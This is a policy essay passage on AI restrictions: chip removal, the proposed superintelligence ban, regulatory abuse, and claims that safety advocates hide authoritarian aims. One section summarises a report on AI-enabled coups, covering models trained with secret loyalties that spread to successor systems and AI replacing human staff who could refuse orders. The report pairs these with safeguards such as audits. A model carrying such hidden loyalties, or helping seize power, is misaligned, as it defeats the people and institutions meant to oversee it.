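The threat of bombing data centres is also credible only against weaker countries. Nobody could safely carry it out against China or the United States, so an agreement between those two would have to last without it. Using force against a foreign government's data centre could start a war, but unlike a police state, it doesn't require anyone to monitor what people do on their laptops.

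### Krueger's three options

David Krueger proposes removing the hardware altogether. Mattila asked him whether governments could instead require a human to approve important decisions, for example by forbidding AI systems to control money. Krueger answered that enforcing such a rule would take unprecedented surveillance, because AI is software that people can run on their own computers.

Krueger sees three options. One is to "let it rip", allowing people to use AI as they like and hoping that it is safe enough and that competition doesn't push them into trusting it too much. Another is to "lock it down", with the government watching what everyone does on every computer, which he calls dangerous because it concentrates power, and which he also expects to fail. He prefers a third option, which is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the means of making them, while leaving people their consumer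 devices. Governments would then not need to watch those devices, because nobody could use them to build or run the most dangerous systems.

This is probably true for a while. Factories for advanced chips cost many billions of dollars and take years to build, even with ASML's help. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild AI infrastructure if the world had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on factories, which are much easier to find than a program on a laptop.

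Consumer devices are the weak point of such restrictions in the long run. If a group secretly connected 1,000 good gaming cards and ran them at 40% of full speed, it would need nearly 50 years to perform 10^26 calculations, enough to train a frontier model of early 2025. But if training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, then five years later the same group could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. If a truly dangerous model needed 100 times as much computing, the group would have to wait about four more years.

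If progress continued at a tenth of that pace, the five years would become 50. Progress would surely slow a lot if researchers lost their AI chips, since they would also lose the AI models that now help with the research. Nobody knows how much it would slow, but Krueger's plan could plausibly avoid mass surveillance for a couple of decades, which might be long enough to learn how to control AI. Krueger says that the problem could take decades or might be effectively unsolvable for the current kind of AI, in which case governments would eventually have to choose between his first two options.

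His plan also wouldn't remove the models that people have already downloaded. The largest ones run badly or not at all on an ordinary computer, but smaller ones work well and are improving. If a very dangerous model that could run on a gaming computer were released before the ban, destroying data centres would no longer be enough.

Mattila objects that such controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise, and might violate the First Amendment. That is a bigger problem for MIRI's research rules than for Krueger's plan to remove chips. Seizing chips takes property, which the US Constitution allows for public use if the government pays for it. This would be enormously expensive, and phones would also be worse, because the factories that make AI chips also make good phone chips. MIRI's treaty would let these factories keep operating under supervision,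 which is cheaper but requires inspectors for as long as the chips exist.

Delay makes both plans harder to carry out. MIRI's researchers wrote theirs in 2025, when they thought existing models could do little to help create a superintelligence. They wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people used models as well as how companies trained them, which would be more invasive. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

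A government that waits to restrict AI until dangerous systems run on cheap hardware will have only intrusive ways to stop them. People who fear a surveillance state therefore have a reason to want limits early, if they think limits will be needed at all.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, as Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reports. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen.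 Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve.

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the bill would hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to their promises to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards.

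Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill covers superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these traits, and a system needs only one to be illegal. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", according to their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. By that description, the leading companies' current models would be illegal.

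The sponsors might not mind much, since they want to halt frontier development and have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. But the bill also makes it illegal to possess or fund a system with one of these traits, which include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A student who had downloaded a capable open-weight model might be breaking the law. Enforcing that would mean looking inside people's computers, which a law aimed at a few large companies shouldn't require by accident.

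Reason also points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Since nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities, engineers might not know until a training run was over whether it had been a crime. A limit on computing power measures danger more crudely, but a company can calculate in advance whether a training run would exceed it.

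The sponsors seem to have noticed part of this problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office's 3 September announcement, defined superintelligence to include AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do already. The version the sponsors introduced on 23 September narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, but its list of precursor traits undoes much of the improvement.

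In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and hoped some Republicans might support it. A shorter bill could be better, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that Reason says the original bill uses once and never explains. Almost every AI company already uses AI to write code, so a workable law might ban AI from running the whole process of designing and training its successor without human approval, but still allow ordinary coding tools.

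### Safety powers in political hands

The president could choose and dismiss the cabinet secretary who would run the new department. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary on the bill, takes the dangers of AI seriously but raises the concern that politics would influence which systems the department approved. Conservatives might fear that a Democratic secretary would demand that chatbots express progressive opinions. Safety advocates have reason to worry that the department would approve too much. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A secretary who agreed with him could approve everything, and companies could then tell the public that the government had found their models safe.

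The US government has already punished a company over its safety rules. In *From oversight to coercion*, Gregory, a philosopher who studies the rule of law, describes how Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that stopped the Pentagon from using its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered the federal government to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI made a deal to replace it. Gregory argues that governments with authoritarian habits can redefine "safety" to mean that the state can control a system, and then use safety regulation to make companies obey.

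The administration did this with its powers as a customer, so rejecting AI safety laws wouldn't have protected Anthropic. But a licensing department would make the threat much worse. A company can still sell to everyone else after losing the Pentagon's business, but it may have to close if it loses its licence. An official could also threaten a company privately, without refusing a licence, and the public might never find out.

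The newsletter From the New World makes a related prediction in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, which attacks *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that proposed standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. The post warns that regulators would gain control of AI and hardware companies and make them censor people. It concedes that targeting these companies at least spares ordinary users, which is hard to reconcile with its title. The title also goes too far because many democracies license drug companies and nuclear plants. But the fear of censorship is reasonable, since a chatbot company knows much more about its users' opinions than a drug company does.

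How much a government could abuse these powers depends a lot on what officials have to judge. An official who decides whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence has plenty of room to favour friends and punish enemies. There is much less room when the official only checks whether a training run used more than 10^24 calculations, and a company could prove in court that it stayed below the limit. Rules about chips and calculations are also less useful for censorship, because they don't depend on the content of a model's output. MIRI's list of approved training methods would bring back some of the officials' discretion, so its treaty would need to let developers appeal to someone outside the two governments that enforce it.

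An essay in New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that frightened democracies tend to resort to emergency powers, and says that AI laws should be open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It praises much of the European Union's AI Act but criticizes the lack of an expiry date to force a proper rethink. Expiry dates would suit an American licensing law well, because Congress would have to review the department's conduct before renewing its powers.

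Expiry dates would be more awkward in a treaty. MIRI proposes lifting restrictions only when conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after researchers have spent years solving alignment problems. An agreement that lapsed every five years would give voters a regular chance to end it, but China would be less willing to give up its chips if one close vote in Congress could release the United States from its obligations.

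## Are advocates hiding authoritarian aims, and how have they answered?

Some critics think AI safety advocates want power for its own sake, and inspectors and licensing agencies are most dangerous when people like that control them. These critics say that talk of extinction is an excuse for world government, or that somebody with other aims is secretly paying for it. These are claims about motives, so they need different evidence from the claim that a long ban would end in mass surveillance whatever its supporters wanted.

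### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, makes the most developed version of the argument, in religious terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that two famous stories about the Antichrist, both more than a century old, fail to explain why everyone submits to him after his hypnotic speeches. He thinks nuclear weapons supplied the explanation, because people who are frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a world government that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul.

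Thiel's main evidence is Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, in which Bostrom says that solving problems of international coordination takes effective global governance. Thiel reasons that stopping everyone from programming dangerous AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He adds that a world state would be harder to escape than earlier tyrannies, because there would be nowhere else to go. He thinks people should worry about both dangerous AI and a world state, but more about the world state, since hardly anyone worries about it now.

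Thiel's criticism became more personal in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In the opening lecture he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The article adds that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005.

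Thiel doesn't accuse advocates of hiding authoritarian aims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that the "legionnaires" are unwitting. They build treaties and regulators for good reasons, and somebody worse takes control of them later. The worry is reasonable, because frightened people do give governments powers that outlast the emergency. Thiel's own example is the financial surveillance that grew up after the Patriot Act of 2001.

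He is less accurate about what the advocates want. Bostrom describes total surveillance without recommending it, and David Krueger wants to remove AI chips partly so that nobody has to watch people's computers. Yudkowsky wants a treaty, and countries can join one without giving up self-government, as the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done even though it has its own inspectors.

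The theory is also almost impossible to test. In the older of the two stories, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the Antichrist is a humanitarian whom nearly everyone admires, so even good behavior by advocates fits the theory. Lichtenberg complains that the theory closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with the Antichrist's infantry. He also notes that the villain closely resembles anyone who might regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel partly concedes that his own side has the same problem, saying in passages quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* that companies like PayPal and Palantir get "partially co-opted" by the state.

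Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations had rejected Thiel's view. His reply may be right about theology, but the political worry about authoritarian aims doesn't depend on the Bible.

### Hoaxes and hidden backers

Trump, more crudely, accuses advocates of lying. In mid-September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and attacked "Traitors, and Leakers", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings* reports his prediction that the public would soon learn that his opponents work for people who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind". He didn't name these people. He argued mostly by comparing the warnings to other things he calls hoaxes, including climate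 change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, offered a milder reading. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he says Trump only meant that people won't all be dead in ten years. If so, Trump was disagreeing with a forecast, which doesn't imply that the people who made it were conspiring.

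Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He evidently found this suspicious, but it is better evidence of sincerity than of a hidden motive. His claim also contradicts the other popular theory on the right, that the companies want rules to shut out competitors, since the same rules could hardly both bankrupt OpenAI and protect it from competition. RedState's *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026) takes that view, and says the companies exaggerated the attack on Hugging Face to get such rules.

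RedState has some evidence, quoting the founders of two AI companies. One says that OpenAI's agents did what they were told and lacked adequate guardrails. The other says OpenAI failed to build its test environment properly and wasn't monitoring the agents. These criticisms are fair and undermine talk of a robot rebellion, but a company that can't contain its own software would benefit from some supervision whether or not the software rebelled.

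PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) focuses on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Politicians and journalists spread his warning so quickly that PJ Media, following the investigative journalist Parker Thayer, concludes that somebody had planned the launch. That may well be true, since people who resign to make a point often tell allies and reporters beforehand, and campaigns and companies often time their announcements. But planning the publicity doesn't show that the real aim differs from the stated one. PJ Media also quotes a physicist who says that China most wants to shut down new American data centres. China might well welcome that, but this isn't evidence that it paid anyone.

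*Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026), published in the conservative magazine The New American, raises the possibility of a "scheme for control" and notes that experts have been giving the same warning for more than a decade. That history seems to count against a scheme, because when Yudkowsky and Bostrom started, there was hardly an AI industry to control and most people ignored them.

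### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that hidden backers were behind the non-profits that opposed its restructuring, so its lawyers used Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring to subpoena documents from the groups. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the groups' opposition raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination", Zeff reports.

One target was The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted the source, date and amount of all the group's funding, and all its communications about OpenAI's structure. Johnston said that if Musk was funding the group, he was being "very thrifty about it", since it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

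The suspicion had some basis. Musk had an obvious interest in damaging OpenAI, Encode had filed a brief in his case, and Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another recipient, in 2015. But that donation was public, and groups that think a charity is giving away its assets have their own reason to object. The Midas Project said that it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. It had even said that he ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

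OpenAI also used the subpoenas to request documents that had little to do with Musk, including Encode's on SB 53 and another group's on SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed. These would have shown OpenAI how its opponents lobby. The judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for part of this evidence-gathering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to get. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought the demands would deter critics and cost small groups a lot in legal fees. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused.

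OpenAI stood by its suspicions. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She also filed a complaint with a California regulator, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. In it she made the more specific accusation, which the regulator can investigate, that one of the groups, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, broke lobbying law and hid ties to Musk.

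A jury has since found against Musk in one of his cases, and OpenAI still says he and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign. The verdict concerned Musk's claims and doesn't show who paid the non-profits. Even if he had secretly funded all of them, that would be evidence of a feud between two AI companies, not of a plan for authoritarian rule.

### What advocates publish and what they leave out

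Advocates have published the most coercive parts of their proposals. MIRI's draft treaty would have governments track researchers through interviews and intelligence gathering, and Yudkowsky made his case for airstrikes in Time magazine. People hiding authoritarian aims would be unlikely to publish these proposals. The same objection applies to Beijing's talk of a "hidden agenda", since Amodei announced his plans for China in an essay. Publishing a plan doesn't make it less authoritarian, but it lets people debate the plan without having to guess what it is.

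Other parts of the movement have been less open. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) complains that most AI policy groups and think tanks care too much about respectability. Alfour devised ControlAI's plan to lobby lawmakers by telling them directly about superintelligence and extinction risk, which he says most politicians had never heard of. According to Transformer, safety advocates long preferred closed-door meetings, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence.

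If a think tank asks a senator for incident reports without disclosing that its staff expect human extinction or want a halt, the senator would have some reason to feel misled on finding out. This omission is a real fault, and the closest thing to a hidden agenda that the evidence supports. But these groups played down their fear, while later critics accuse the movement of exaggerating it.

### AI-enabled coups

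A movement that secretly wanted to seize power with AI would also have little reason to explain how to prevent such a takeover. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) do this in detail in *AI-enabled coups*, which they wrote for Forethought, an Oxford research group that includes William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A coup leader wouldn't need the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their work.

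Davidson and his co-authors think the likeliest leaders of such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the people who run frontier AI projects, and that it could happen in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which advanced AI would make one easier:

- A leader could replace staff with AI that is loyal to that leader personally and not to the law.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model during training. If the army later used the model, or if developers used it to build its successors, the loyalty could spread without anybody noticing.
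- A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

As safeguards, AI developers should set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several outside parties so that nobody has a monopoly. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army's drones, planning software and communications all ran on one company's model, the army would depend on that company's honesty. With three suppliers, a conspirator would have to corrupt at least two of them.

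Thiel should find much to like in these safeguards. Their purpose is to avoid depending on one person, whereas Trump thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as NDTV reports.

The report also raises problems for some advocates. Sharing the strongest systems with more people makes a coup harder but theft and misuse easier, which is why Anthropic restricted its Mythos models. Any plan that puts the world's AI chips in a few supervised sites also tempts whoever controls those sites to seize the chips. MIRI's treaty partly addresses this by having rival governments inspect each other, but that is less reassuring to people living under one of those governments.

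### The argument about power-seeking

Some advocates concede a weaker form of the charge. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power whatever its members want. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, and recruits students.

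Ngo gives several reasons for this. Advocates judge actions by their results and think time is short, and many want a central plan because they doubt the rest of the world will act in time. They also focus on winning over elites. He says these traits are often appropriate, but he thinks the world defends itself against groups that seem to be gathering power, even for good purposes, so advocates should expect a backlash. He wrote this in 2024, before the White House memo, the subpoenas and Trump's posts. He recommends that advocates worry less about getting their own people into positions of influence and more about legitimacy, which includes informing the public, and about the general competence of whoever ends up making the decisions.

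Ngo's readers on LessWrong raised some good objections. One asked whether going to a networking event would count as power-seeking. Ngo answered that a single event obviously wouldn't, but pitching oneself to every powerful person one can find would. Another said the community isn't a single power base, and many of its members dislike the plan of getting powerful first and solving the problem later. Others thought the backlash had simpler causes, such as bad diplomacy or companies using "safety" as advertising.

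The most revealing reply came from a forum commenter who thought public legitimacy wouldn't achieve much and that people close to the movement would have to hold power. This is only one person's view, but it is exactly what critics suspect advocates believe, and it follows naturally from believing that everyone will die unless the right decisions are made soon.

MIRI used to plan for something more drastic, which it called a "pivotal act". A careful group would build a powerful AI first and use it to do one thing that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example in 2022 was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said this only illustrated the scale required. A small group that did this without asking anyone would be imposing its will on the world. That year Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected that merely planning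 such an act would make others distrust the planners and race against them.

Critics who want evidence of authoritarian thinking in AI safety would do better to cite the pivotal act than the Antichrist. But advocates discussed the idea of a pivotal act on public websites, and MIRI now focuses on persuading governments to sign a treaty. That change might reflect a new respect for consent, or just a loss of confidence that anyone could safely build an AI to carry out such an act. Either way, the treaty needs the agreement of elected politicians.

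### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. Transformer reports that he was carrying a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years.

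PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned the attack. Many of the people who cheered it online seemed to have no connection with the movement and to simply hate rich executives. Thirty-four messages on a server that anyone can join don't make PauseAI responsible for the attack.

It is harder to say whether the message itself encourages violence. If a young man believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone he loves, attacking one of them may look like self-defence. Transformer answers that climate activists have described an existential threat for decades without a corresponding wave of attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Even people who aren't pacifists have a practical reason to reject such attacks,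 because killing the head of one AI company wouldn't stop the others and would probably turn the public and the government against anyone who wanted a halt.

Advocates can still be careless about this. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk, said on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him when clips of his remarks surfaced, a little over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

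### How to test a motive

Statements like PauseAI's don't reveal much about motives, because almost any organisation would make them. Imagine a critic who thinks a group is equally likely to be sincere or to secretly want power. If 99% of sincere groups and 95% of power-seeking ones would condemn a firebombing, the condemnation should lower the critic's suspicion only from 50% to 49%. If 80% of sincere groups but only 20% of power-seeking ones would support a rule that hurt their own interests, seeing a group do so should lower the suspicion from 50% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but outsiders clearly learn more about a group's motives when it acts against its own interests than when it condemns violence.

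Three choices seem especially useful for judging advocates' aims: whether they accept limits on themselves, on their own government and its armed forces, and on their friends. Anyone who wanted AI power for their own side would be reluctant to accept at least one of these limits.

The movement as a whole does rather badly on military uses of AI. Most campaigns for a pause barely mention military or intelligence work, and some advocates admit that safety groups avoid the subject because they want to keep working with governments. Lennard complains from the left that the argument over apocalypse and redemption leaves out "AI war machines". There are exceptions, such as the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015. But people have reason to question the motives of a group that wants emergency powers over AI and keeps quiet about how its own country's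 military uses it.

**MIRI** does well on most of this. Yudkowsky's proposed halt explicitly had no exception for governments or militaries, and the draft treaty would bind the United States as tightly as China. MIRI is also willing to oppose its friends. Its donor Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic, yet MIRI's Nate Soares spoke in March 2026 at a protest that gathered outside Anthropic's office. MIRI's willingness to accept limits on itself is weaker evidence, because it doesn't train frontier models and would lose little in a halt. The treaty is also mainly about building new models, so it would do little to stop an army from putting existing ones in drones. MIRI's past writing about a pivotal act also counts against it.

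**Anthropic** has more to lose, so its choices are better evidence of its aims. Its endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence, though, because the law mostly required what it already did. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. That is the right rule, but outsiders would need the kind of audit that Davidson and colleagues recommend to know whether training made Claude follow it.

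Anthropic's strongest evidence against the charge is that it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost the government's business as a result. A company trying to gain power through the American state would probably have given in. But Anthropic didn't oppose military AI in general. It had been supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Thiel's Palantir since 2024, and Amodei wants democracies to have the stronger weapons. His plan also treats American companies more gently than Chinese ones, since it would slow the former by agreement and the latter by cutting off their chips. This fits someone who sincerely wants democracies to win, but it can't reassure people who don't trust those democracies.

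**Coefficient Giving** is the hardest of the three to judge. It publishes its grants, which is how its critics know so much about them, and it also funds Transformer's criticism of the movement. But no voter or shareholder can overrule it, and few laws that advocates propose would restrict a foundation. Its best-known policy grants went to CSET and RAND, which advise the national security establishment, and former CSET staff helped to design controls on China's chips rather than limits on the Pentagon. It also has close ties to Anthropic through Moskovitz and Karnofsky. It gave MIRI about $7.7 million in 2020, before MIRI was campaigning for a halt. A large grant today to people who want to close Anthropic would be much better evidence that the foundation doesn't favour the company.
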